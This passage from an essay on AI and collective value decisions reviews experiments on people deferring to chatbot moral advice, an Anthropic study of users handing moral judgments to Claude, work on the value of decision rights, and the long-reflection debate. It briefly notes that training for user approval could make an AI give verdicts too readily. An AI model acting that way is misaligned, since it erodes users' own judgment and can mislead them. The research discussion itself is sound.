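Most participants (80%) also said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Many of them must have been mistaken. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so without it the groups should have judged about the same. But the judgments participants said they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had received. People can therefore sincerely regard a view as their own even though they would have held the opposite view if the AI had recommended it.

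The same researchers then tested whether it was ChatGPT's arguments that changed people's judgments. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people the bridge dilemma with advice from ChatGPT, and removed the arguments from half of the advice. The table shows how many people thought it right to push the stranger.

| Advisor named | Reasons given | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
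|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| A moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| A moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The reasons made no significant difference. Taken at face value, the first row means that at least 43% of people would have changed their answer if ChatGPT had changed its advice. Those who followed the advice rated it more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT, though the wording was the same and they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people may have found the advice plausible because they had already followed it.

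These are large effects, but the study took about five minutes, and participants had nothing at stake and probably little experience with situations like the trolley dilemma. Someone who has nursed a dying parent is likely to have firmer views about assisted dying. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies, with 1,925 people in total, in which ChatGPT's advice did not affect every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant.

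### Good reasons, no reasons and bad reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) uses much more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. British participants in the study, which was led from the University of Kent, marked their answers on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

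In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Some believed it came from ChatGPT and others believed it came from a philosopher. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but his advice was no more persuasive.

The second experiment tested whether people take an AI's past performance into account. The 490 participants answered a dilemma and then tried a chatbot that gave either useful or absurd advice. The absurd version told one participant who asked about lazy teammates that daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant would help. The chatbot then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice about their original dilemma, either selfish or generous. The two kinds of advice moved people about 24 points apart if the chatbot had been useful before, and about 29 points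 apart if it had been absurd. That difference could easily be chance, so having given absurd advice did not detectably weaken the chatbot's influence.

In the third experiment, the chatbot recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants. Some saw good reasons for it, some saw only a restatement of the dilemma, and some saw nonsense, such as a warning that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation with only a restatement moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons had no significantly larger effect. Nonsense moved people about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this last result and treat it cautiously. They think people check each answer for obvious faults and defer if it seems good enough.

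The result for good reasons is a little less striking than it sounds, because the restated dilemma still mentioned that the laptop would fetch $300 online, which is the main reason to break the promise. Good reasons may also have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. The average shift across the two groups was about 8.4 points, so if the groups were about the same size, good reasons moved people by roughly 10 points. On average, both groups still favoured keeping the promise after reading the advice.

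Even so, the study raises a problem for process ownership. Suppose a member of an assembly changes her vote because the AI recommends a terminal-illness rule, then repeats its argument that "unbearable suffering" is hard to measure. She can give a reason to a patient the rule excludes, but that reason may have had little to do with why she changed her mind, and we could not tell by listening to her. A check that rejects only obvious nonsense would also let through a well-argued law that was wrong.

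The study also bears on the middle position, that an AI should give arguments but no verdict. All three versions of the advice in the last experiment included a recommendation. If people were persuaded mostly by the recommendation, removing it might greatly reduce the AI's influence and leave them with arguments to assess for themselves. A fourth group shown only the reasons would have tested this.

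### What people ask for in real conversations

In the experiments, people received advice they had not asked for. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what people seek out, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small AI model first discarded conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, hand over value judgments to the AI, or hand over actions that express their values. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations and used AI to group and summarise them.

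Anthropic published the rates for value judgments:

| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sometimes asks the AI's opinion on values but keeps her own authority | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly lets the AI judge what is right and wrong | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | About 1 in 2,100 |

By Lange's standard, the mild cases may be good uses of advice. The moderate and severe cases together make up about one conversation in 190, but the line between mild and moderate is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The model could often have confused asking for an opinion with handing over the judgment and still have reached that level of agreement.

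The overall rate is low partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software. For all three risks combined, Anthropic reports moderate or severe cases in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 6% about society and culture, and 3% about legal and government topics. Most of the value judgments concerned people in the user's life, or whether the user had behaved badly, so they are weak evidence of how someone would use an AI to decide on a law.

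Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. They also gave conversations with moderate or severe risks a thumbs-up more often than average. Training an AI to earn users' approval could therefore make it give verdicts too readily. Among conversations that users rated, the share with such risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why.

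The study measures the potential for harm. It found no clear case of someone adopting a value judgment that was not authentically hers, but it could hardly have found one, because it relied on users expressing regret within the same conversation. Its idea of harm is also open to dispute. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, which is close to the third position. A moral realist might say that some of these users were learning something true. And someone who asks "am I wrong?" may only want the AI to agree with her, in which case she has given up little of her own judgment.

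Regret was easier to find when people had acted on the AI's words. In about fifty cases, users sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many soon regretted it, and some said "It wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues note that members of the House of Commons also appear to use AI to help write speeches. A member who read out an AI's case against assisted dying might publicly commit herself to reasons she had never held, and her colleagues would then spend the debate answering those reasons.

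### One advisor for everyone

If deference undermines process ownership, it did so long before AI, because people have long followed clergy, parties and friends. Few would say that a voter who trusts her party has given up her citizenship. In the moral experiments, advice influenced people about as much when they thought it came from a human as when they thought it came from an AI. Ikeda likewise found that ChatGPT influenced people about as much as an expert did, and that people who were more afraid of being wrong were more susceptible to both.

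AI changes how easily people can get advice and how many of them get it from the same source. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people follow moral advice because it offers an easy escape from a dilemma, and a chatbot can offer one at any hour. Priests and party leaders disagree with one another, so their influence partly cancels out across a parliament, but one AI that advised every member could push them all in the same direction. The Commons rejected assisted dying by only 16 votes, so nine members changing sides would have reversed the result. An AI that swayed only 2% of those voting could have decided the law, even if everyone else had made up their own minds.

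All the experiments on moral advice described here tested people individually, and a group might do better. Suppose each of five members has a 30% chance of spotting a mistake in the AI's advice. If their chances are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one will spot it. But anyone who does must then persuade the others, who may think the AI is more likely to be right.

The group studies described earlier do not settle this question, because the Habermas Machine and the neutral facilitators helped groups talk without recommending a verdict. A direct test would give several citizens' juries the same witnesses, but tell some that an AI favours a rule limited to terminal illness and others that it favours a wider one. If the verdicts still followed the recommendations after weeks of discussion, the juries would mostly have been approving the AI's choice. Researchers could also ask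 each juror to defend the jury's rule to a patient it excluded, and see whether the juror could answer questions that the AI's argument did not cover.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

The simplest remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't prevent it. The pathologists made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones. In the second and third Kent experiments, participants also answered before they saw the advice, and many then changed their answers. An assembly should still do this, because written first answers would at least show how many members changed their minds after hearing from the AI. Those members could then explain why.

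Explanations are a less dependable remedy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. An explanation that cites figures on how often Belgian doctors fail to report assisted deaths could help members, because they could look the figures up. But they can't look up whether control over one's death matters more than protection from pressure, so an explanation of that may only make the recommendation sound better. The paper also cites recent work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

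Telling people that their advisor was a chatbot did not protect them from its influence in the trolley experiments. Twenty hours of training did not prevent errors in the Pakistani trial, but it may have reduced them, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The West Point cadets' better results might be due to their training or to the kind of people the academy admits.

Specific warnings have shown more promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgments of three AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the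 true benefit could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

Assisted dying has no benchmark of correct answers, so an assembly could not copy the whole method. It could still ask several models the same question and warn members when the models disagreed. Disagreement would be a good reason to examine the question more closely, but agreement between models with similar training would prove little.

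An assembly could go further and give members two AI advisors that argue for opposite conclusions. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* similarly suggests asking a chatbot for alternative arguments, but none of the experiments described here tested this. Because the advisors would disagree, members could not avoid the decision by following "the AI". They might still side with whichever advisor wrote better, and an AI required to defend a weak position could make it look stronger than it was. A trial could test whether votes follow the style or the argument by swapping the advisors' writing styles between groups.

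## Do people value and accept a decision more when they made it?

An assembly that hears two opposing advisors does more work than one that adopts a single recommendation. That work might be worthwhile even if it did not improve the law, because people may value making a decision for its own sake and may be more willing to obey a law they helped to make.

### What people pay to keep a decision

It is hard to measure how much people value making a decision themselves, because they usually expect a better result that way. A legislator who won't let an AI set the rules for assisted dying may want to make the choice herself, or she may think the AI would choose badly. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) reports an experiment that separates these motives.

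The participants, mostly students in Zurich, played a game in pairs. One player, the principal, starts with the right to decide for both. She picks one of two projects, usually one that pays her more and one that pays her partner, the agent, more. She also picks an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Effort costs money, and whoever makes the decision pays for it. Handing the decision to the agent therefore saves her that cost, but he will almost certainly pick the project he prefers.

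The principal decides whether to delegate by naming the lowest effort she would accept from the agent, without knowing what effort he has chosen. If his effort is at least that high, he gets the decision, and otherwise she keeps it. Her best strategy is to name the effort at which she would be equally happy to delegate or to keep the decision. If she named a lower one, she might lose the decision to an agent who was not trying hard enough for her, and if she named a higher one, she might keep a decision she would rather have given up.

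In one of the ten versions of the game, the principal gets 220 points if her preferred project succeeds, 190 if the agent's does, and 100 if the project fails. Suppose she would choose an effort of 60, which takes 36 points off her winnings. If she keeps the decision, she has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, or 136 on average. If the agent takes over with an effort of 40, she has a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100, which is also 136 on average. A principal who cared only about her average winnings would therefore name 40 as the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide. One who named 60 would give up the decision only for a gamble worth at least 154 points on average, about 13% more than she would get by keeping it.

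That gap could arise because she dislikes risk or cares about the agent's winnings, rather than because she values deciding. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues therefore turned each principal's choices into pairs of lotteries. One lottery had the odds and payoffs of keeping the decision, and the other had those of delegating it at exactly her minimum effort. She stated the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of each lottery, under rules that made it best for her to answer honestly. The lotteries appeared in random order, and nobody told her that they came from the game.

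Her feelings about risk and about other people's money should affect both parts in the same way. Her choices in the game showed that she was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. If she then values the delegation lottery more, keeping the decision must have had some value to her beyond the lottery itself, and the difference is how much money she was willing to give up for it. On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more. About 83% valued them more, and 16% valued them less.

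The researchers checked several other explanations, including that people keep a decision because they feel luckier when they are involved. But 91% of the principals would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves. The amount principals would give up to keep a decision roughly doubled when all the payoffs doubled, so it could be substantial when a lot is at stake.

Players valued making the decision themselves least in the games where the two players' interests conflicted most. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people enjoy making a decision less when it harms someone else. Any law on assisted dying will disappoint many people, so legislators might value making that decision less than the Zurich average suggests, and some might be relieved to give it up.

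### Self-reliance and quarrels

The principals could have had several reasons to pay for control. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) repeated the experiment with 274 principals in France and Japan and varied who would take over the decision.

| Who takes over | What the principal gains by keeping the decision |
|---|---|
| Another person | Independence from that person, power over that person, and carrying out her own decision |
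| A computer program acting for a passive person | Power over that person, and carrying out her own decision |
| A computer program alone | Carrying out her own decision |

The difference between the first two rows shows how much people pay for independence, and the difference between the last two shows how much they pay for power. Neither motive had a clear positive effect on what people paid in either country. When only a program could take over, principals still valued the delegation lotteries about 37 points more in France and 41 points more in Japan. Ferreira and colleagues call this remaining motive self-reliance. The price of control ranged from 13% to 25% across the countries and versions.

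This result bears on the argument that an AI ruler nobody owned would not make anyone a social inferior. Such a ruler may satisfy people who want independence from others, but not people who want to carry out their own decisions. The program in this experiment was a poor stand-in for an AI advisor, though, because it chose its effort at random. People might give up a decision more easily to an AI they believed was wiser than they were. Ferreira and colleagues also discuss an experiment with a different design in which people did pay for independence.

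People in an assembly share control over decisions, and they might value shared control less than individual control. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had some principals play in pairs who could chat online and had to agree on every choice. The 30 pairs paid about as much for control as 60 individuals did, 17.6% compared with 17.0%. But the 21 pairs in which neither member reported feeling excluded or giving up on the discussion paid only 8.6%, and in four of the ten games their price was not clearly above zero. The other nine pairs, in which at least one member reported either problem, paid 38.7%.

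If assemblies behave like this, one that agrees easily might hand a decision to an AI without much regret, while one that quarrels might resist giving it up, even though it may need help more. But nine pairs is a very small sample, and the researchers did not choose which pairs would quarrel, so some may have quarrelled because both members cared a lot about being in control.

### A vote on the village project

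These experiments measure how much people value control over a decision that affects two or three players. A citizen who votes on a law has almost no control over the result, so we can infer little from these experiments about whether she will be happier with a law she voted on.

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, tested this in 49 Indonesian villages that were about to apply for development money. Each village had to propose one project for everybody, such as a road or an irrigation system, and one chosen by women. In some villages, selected at random, all adults could vote on the general project and all women on the women's project. In the others, each project was chosen at a meeting attended mostly by officials, neighbourhood heads and representatives of village groups. Both kinds of village drew up their lists of possible projects in the same way.

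The vote did not change the general type of project that villages chose, but it made people much happier with the result. The share of villagers who said the project matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, and the share who expected to benefit from it rose by 18. Villagers also knew more about the project and said they were more willing to contribute labour or materials. Their approval of the village head and of Indonesia's president did not change significantly, so the vote had not simply made them more positive about everything.

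Compared with meetings, voting moved the women's projects towards poorer parts of the village, and the general projects towards places that were more central but had fewer people. The increase in satisfaction remained after Olken adjusted for the features of the chosen project and for how well it matched each person's preferences. He also checked whether village leaders had bought off people who lost out, but found no systematic evidence that they had.

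This is good evidence that taking part makes people more satisfied, but the villagers did not have to do much reasoning. Voting took about ten minutes, while a meeting took about three hours. The meetings were more like a citizens' convention, because a few people discussed the options on behalf of everyone else, and the public was less satisfied after the meetings than after the vote. A country that wanted its people to accept a law on assisted dying might therefore gain more from a referendum than from another convention. The referendum could be on a law that an AI had written, and voters might then be satisfied without having process ownership of it.

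### Rules chosen by vote

People who say they are satisfied with a decision may still not follow it. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) studied how people behave after voting in a policy meant to encourage cooperation.

Groups that vote for such a policy may contain more cooperative people to begin with, so if they cooperate more than groups that had the policy imposed on them, the vote may not be the reason. Dal Bó and colleagues solved this problem in the laboratory by having a computer sometimes disregard the votes and decide at random whether to impose the policy. They could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same policy, but differed in whether it came from the vote or the computer. The policy increased cooperation more when the participants had chosen it democratically.

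*The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, confirmed this result with a different statistical method. It also reports an experiment in which people worked at a task for pay that did not depend on anyone else's effort. In that experiment, choosing the policy democratically made no difference.

One possible explanation is that a vote shows people that others also want to cooperate. This would encourage someone who is willing to pay a tax only if others pay it too. It would have less effect on a doctor deciding whether to report an assisted death, who may not care what other doctors do. Most of the Belgian doctors who failed to report such deaths did not regard what they had done as euthanasia, so a clearer definition would probably improve reporting more than a vote would. If this explanation is right, a vote should also make people more willing to follow a policy that an AI proposed.

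### Getting the outcome one wants

Procedures may still matter much less than outcomes. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 main experiments in Sweden that varied both how a decision was made and whether people got the outcome they wanted. In 18 of them, participants imagined a decision, such as whether local schools should ban religious symbols. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 per class on average, to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party.

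Overall, getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. The gap was larger in the experiment with travellers at Gothenburg's main station. Getting the outcome they wanted raised acceptance by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while having citizens decide by referendum instead of experts raised it by 0.10. By these estimates, a referendum raises acceptance about as much as moving a quarter of the public from the losing side to the winning side.

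A procedure affects acceptance mainly by seeming fair, but this indirect effect is small. Among the travellers, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each one-point rise in perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378. Multiplied together, these give an effect on acceptance of only about 0.11. People also judged every procedure less fair when they lost. Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign that perceived fairness increased acceptance more among losers than among winners.

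Eight of the experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts, which is probably the closest parallel to a decision by an AI. The effects of voting ranged from −0.04 to 0.18, with a simple average of about 0.06. The four largest effects came from imagined decisions about religious symbols. In the two experiments where classes decided what to do with real money, the effects were 0.04 and −0.04, and neither was clearly different from zero.

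Olken's results look much more favourable to voting than the Swedish ones, perhaps because of what the vote replaced. In Olken's Indonesian villages, it replaced meetings in which village leaders were prominent, and seven years before the study an authoritarian government was still vetting candidates for village head. The Swedish experiments compared voting with expert administrators, whom many Swedes may trust. If this explanation is right, how much people would resent an AI's law depends on whether they see the AI as a neutral expert or as the tool of whoever controls it.

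Politicians can also win acceptance by how they treat people who disagree with them. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson found that listening to citizens and explaining a decision won more approval than following majority opinion. But this approach worked only if people believed that the politicians had paid attention, and the losing side found that hard to believe. Patients excluded by an AI's law might not believe that the AI had listened to them either, even if it explained the law patiently.

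### When an AI would take over

People's willingness to involve an AI depends on what it would do. In Park and colleagues' study, the most popular advisor argued from people's values but against the decision those values favoured. When participants imagined giving the advisors new tasks, such as drafting a message for them to check, their preference shifted by about 13 percentage points towards the advisor that shared both their values and their decision. People seem to welcome disagreement more from an AI that advises them than from one that acts on their behalf.

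Participants were also about three times as likely to reject every advisor when an advisor would act for them as when they would only consult it. They may have wanted to rely on themselves, as the French and Japanese students did, or they may have doubted that the AI would act well. Researchers could find out which by rerunning the Zurich game with a capable AI as the agent. The tasks were also imaginary and the dilemmas personal, and someone who won't let an AI answer a friend's invitation might still let it write a tax law.

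*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between applying a moral rule and deciding what the rule should be. In its first four studies, participants read about a company that had put either an AI or a human in charge of enforcing its ethical standards, and they rated the company or its products more highly when the enforcer was an AI. In the third study, about a bank, the average rating was 5.2 out of 7 with an AI and 4.2 with a human. Participants also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives. But the scenarios mentioned financial incentives to cut corners, such as executives' bonuses, which gave people a specific reason to distrust the human.

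The fifth study asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 for the human to 100 for the AI. When the job was to enforce existing labour standards, the average answer was 46.9, not clearly different from an even split. When the job was to decide what the standards should be, it was 34.5. Participants asked about setting the standards were more likely to say that moral decisions need a human, and less likely to mention that an AI has no selfish motives.

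This distinction applies to Albania's plan to let an AI award public contracts. People who think officials are corrupt could welcome an AI that applied fixed criteria but object to one that chose the criteria itself. But consumers may not judge a clothing company the way citizens judge a government. Those consumers may also be wrong about the AI's motives, since a company can build an AI that has no interests of its own but still serves the company's.

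Many Europeans in a survey that Lechterman cites would replace some politicians with AI, yet Germans in another study were less willing to join a discussion if an AI would run it. People may see AI as a way around politicians' self-interest but not as a replacement for talking to one another, which would explain both results. Neither study shows whether people would obey a law made by an AI. A direct test would show people the same law on assisted dying and randomly vary whether they are told that experts, a citizens' assembly, parliament or an AI wrote it. It should include people who are disappointed by the law and measure what they do as well as what they say.

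### What non-compliance costs

If people are less willing to follow an AI's law, a worse law of their own might do more good. Suppose an AI writes a law that would do 100 units of good if everyone complied, and an assembly writes one that would do 85. If 75% of people comply with the AI's law and 95% with the assembly's, and the good each law does is proportional to compliance, the AI's law does 75 units of good and the assembly's about 81.

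More generally, let *A* be the good the AI's law would do if everyone complied, and *a* the share of people who do comply. Let *S* and *s* be the same quantities for the law people make themselves. The people's law does more good when *S* × *s* is greater than *A* × *a*, or when *S*/*A* is greater than *a*/*s*. In the example, *a*/*s* is 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79, so the assembly's law could be up to 21% worse than the AI's and still do at least as much good.

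A gap of 20 percentage points in compliance is a large assumption. We can roughly estimate a more realistic gap from the Swedish experiments if we assume that people would accept an AI's law about as well as an expert's, and that 0.01 on the acceptance scale corresponds to one percentage point of compliance. In the table, compliance with the assembly's law stays at 95%, so that law always does about 81 units of good.

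| Effect of a direct vote in the Swedish experiments | Compliance with the AI's law | Good done by the AI's law | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight experiments (0.06) | 89% | 89 | 0.94 |
| Travellers in Gothenburg (0.10) | 85% | 85 | 0.89 |
| Largest of the eight (0.18) | 77% | 77 | 0.81 |

The assembly's law does more good only if compliance with it is more than about 14 percentage points higher, which is true only in the last row. These figures may overstate the assembly's lead in compliance, because in the Swedish experiments the people affected voted themselves, while most citizens would have no part in an assembly's decision. But people might resist an AI's law more than an expert's. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, people chose an AI's ethical advice about seven percentage points less often when they knew it came from an AI.

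The calculation also assumes that breaking a law only reduces the good it does, but a doctor who skips the check for pressure from relatives may do serious harm. Compliance therefore matters more for safeguards than for many other rules. Suppose, in the original example, that complete non-compliance with either law would do 50 units of harm, and partial non-compliance a proportionate amount. The AI's law would then do 62.5 units of net good and the assembly's about 78. But the success of an assisted dying law depends mainly on a small number of doctors and pharmacists, so a patient who qualifies can benefit even if most of her neighbours reject the law.

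Citizens could also amend the AI's draft and then approve it in a referendum, rather than choosing between the AI's law and one they wrote themselves. If the amendments reduced the law's value to 95 but 90% of people complied, it would do 85.5 units of good, more than either law in the original example. Olken's results make this plausible, since villagers became more satisfied when they voted on a list of projects, although the vote did not change how the list was made.

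### Why acceptance is not legitimacy

Social scientists often use the word "legitimacy" for people's belief that a decision is fair or acceptable. Olken, for example, uses villagers' answers about whether a project matched the people's aspirations as a measure of legitimacy. Whether a procedure has the right to bind people is a separate question that a survey cannot settle.

People can accept a decision that nobody had the right to impose on them. A government could get more people to accept and obey an AI's law by pretending that a citizens' assembly had written it, but even if nobody found out, the deception would give people a new complaint against the government. A sham consultation could also exploit people's strong concern for fair procedures. Esaiasson and colleagues cite a warning by the researcher MacCoun that this concern makes people "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation".

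People can also reject a decision that has the right to bind them. The Swedish participants were less willing to accept decisions that went against them, whatever the procedure. If acceptance were the same as legitimacy, a vote would become less legitimate just by disappointing more people. Estlund's test avoids this problem because it disregards unqualified views, so a racist's refusal to obey a law that treats everyone equally does not make the law less legitimate.

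Acceptance still gives an instrumentalist a reason to let people vote, since a law that people ignore has worse results. A proceduralist needs a different argument, because wanting control over a decision does not give anyone a right to it. Bartling and colleagues quote Adam Smith's claim that a democracy of slaveholders would never abolish slavery, because the slaveholders loved domination too much. They might have given up a great deal to keep their decision rights, but they had no legitimate claim to them. The students in France and Japan had a more innocent motive, since they wanted to carry out their own decisions even when no one else was involved. A vote on a law, however, always affects other people too.

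## What human deliberation costs in time, and which decisions can be undone

The old law stays in force while people deliberate. The French convention on the end of life opened on 9 December 2022 (CESE, *Retour sur la Session 1 de la Convention Citoyenne*, 2022). It presented its conclusions on 2 April 2023, after nine sessions (CESE, *La Convention Citoyenne sur la fin de vie conclut ses travaux*, 2023). Its members met on 27 of those 114 days. A patient who had six months to live when President Macron announced the debate in September 2022 would probably have died before the convention reported.

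The citizens were still fast compared with what followed. CESE's *Convention Citoyenne fin de vie* (2023) reports that Macron promised the citizens a bill by the end of that summer, but the law did not appear until August 2026. The convention took only about 8% of the time between the announcement and the law, so most of the time France could have saved was in politics and procedure. An AI could help with some of that, such as the drafting, without answering the value question.

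### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill think that humanity's largest value questions deserve far more time than this. In Ord's book *The Precipice*, humanity would first reach "existential security", meaning that the risk of a catastrophe that destroys its long-term potential is low and stays low. It would then hold a "long reflection" on what it wants. Only after that would it take steps it might be unable to reverse, such as settling other star systems. Estimates of how long the reflection should last range from centuries to millions of years.

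Such long waits can make sense because the results would last so long. Suppose reflection raises the chance of a good choice from 90% to 95%, and nobody can change the choice afterwards. Waiting is then worthwhile if it takes less than one nineteenth of the time for which the choice matters. That is a little over two and a half years for a law that matters for 50 years, and about 53 million years for a choice that matters for a billion years.

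Waiting is worthwhile for much less time when it is dangerous. If each year of waiting adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything at stake, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 54 years, compared with about 54,000 years if the chance is one in a million. This is a good reason to put safety first, as Ord does.

The economist Robin Hanson attacks the plan for a long reflection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that irreversible change is common and usually comes from many small choices, which add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. To prevent this for centuries, some authority would have to control people much more closely than it would to prevent nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government". He adds that people would get used to a static world, and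 that if ending the reflection took a strong consensus, a small group might keep it going forever. Hanson also quotes Felix Stocker, who asks in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

Ord calls this a straw man. In a discussion under Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he says that he and MacAskill would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. Ordinary life and most new technology would carry on. He also doesn't want a formal structure, since humanity has made moral progress over the past three thousand years without one. He would ideally give the process thousands of years.

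Ord's reply answers much of Hanson's objection, because forbidding a few things takes less power than freezing a whole society. But a ban on superintelligence would have to hold everywhere, for thousands of years, against anyone who stood to gain by breaking it. Ord's reply also doesn't cover small choices, which Hanson argues can change society irreversibly. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

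An authority strong enough to protect the reflection might also be bad at reflecting. MacAskill told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that people with total power are less likely to examine their values well, because reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. A world government with no equals would hear little disagreement.

### Thinking faster with AI

Bentham's Bulldog, who wants an eventual handoff, also wants people to think carefully before they transform the universe. In *For A Deep Reflection*, he accepts that nobody can freeze progress for 1,000 years. He suggests that reflection with AI's help might at some point achieve more in a few years than people could in 1,000 years without it. A pause of a few years would need much less central control, so the proposal avoids the most serious part of Hanson's objection.

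Ord says he imagined the reflection taking place before superintelligence, partly because people need not yet run the risk of building it. They could use narrower tools, such as programs that prove theorems. Bentham's Bulldog wants superintelligence to assist with the reflection, so humanity would have to build it, one of the most dangerous steps it could take, before reflecting.

People might also be unable to keep up. If AIs did 1,000 years' worth of philosophy in five years, people would have to absorb 200 years of argument every year. Most would read a summary and take the rest on trust, so the conclusions would not be theirs in the way the French convention's conclusions were its members' own. The plan saves time partly by giving up process ownership.

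Dai doubts that more thinking is the main thing people need. He thinks some human flaws would be hard to fix even with AI's help, such as being bad at philosophy without realising it and caring a great deal about status. He wants humanity to spend a long time correcting itself before building very powerful AI. Ord largely agrees, and sees this correction as part of the long reflection.

A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that any step in a chain of reasoning may be wrong, so the longer people reason without testing their ideas against the world, the likelier they are to have made a serious mistake. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* similarly warns that restricting physical progress could undermine moral progress. For example, however long they debated assisted dying, Belgian legislators had to pass a law to learn how many doctors would leave deaths unreported because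 they did not regard them as euthanasia.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now uses a broader idea that allows such experiments. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes viatopia as an intermediate stage that puts society on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. The long reflection is one proposal for such a stage. He compares people in this position to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

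Some features of a viatopia, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe, would be useful for almost any goal. Others would help society choose its direction by keeping a wide variety of futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time.

People can test each decision by asking whether they could still correct it later, without first settling how many centuries to deliberate. A country could legalise assisted dying tomorrow and pass this test, provided that it could still learn from the results and repeal the law. It would fail if it gave an AI permanent control over the law, even if the AI's first draft was excellent.

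The idea is in tension with MacAskill's wish for these arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. In the interview with Wiblin, he takes the American Constitutional Convention as a model because it fixed a process that allowed experiments instead of fixing an outcome. But the constitution it wrote protected slavery and was hard to amend, so a process can fix outcomes too.

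### Which questions cannot wait

Bentham's Bulldog counts speed among the advantages of handing decisions to AI. He expects rapid technological progress to force people to make many difficult decisions very quickly, including how to manage increasingly complex AIs. Some threats might require a response too fast to keep a human in the loop. Human judgment has improved over time, but he sees no guarantee that it will improve enough before someone makes permanent choices.

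An emergency can require a fast response without requiring a fast answer to a value question. Suppose an AI detects an engineered virus and has ten minutes to decide whether to close a city's airports. People can spend a year beforehand debating the value question of how much disruption to accept to save one life, then give the AI a rule. The AI then has to judge only how dangerous the virus is. Some emergencies will fit no rule, and the AI may have to judge values as well. People could still limit its power to a few days and review its decisions afterwards. Speed is therefore a much better argument for giving AI emergency powers than for letting it settle value questions in general.

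Other questions differ in what happens while people deliberate:

| Question | The cost of waiting | What people could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Who should qualify for assisted dying? | Some patients suffer who should have qualified | Pass a provisional law |
| What rights should digital minds have? | Developers may create huge numbers before any law protects them | Limit their creation, or protect them provisionally |
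| How should people use distant star systems? | Very little, unless someone claims them first | Forbid claims for now |

Bentham's Bulldog thinks most of the future's value depends on how the universe's resources are used, but notes that reaching them would take a very long time. The urgent task is to stop anyone from seizing them, which requires an agreement about claims. People could reach that agreement without first agreeing on the best use of the universe.

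Competition creates many of the remaining deadlines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that legislation is often slow for good reasons, but warns that AI could go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which helps to set that pace.

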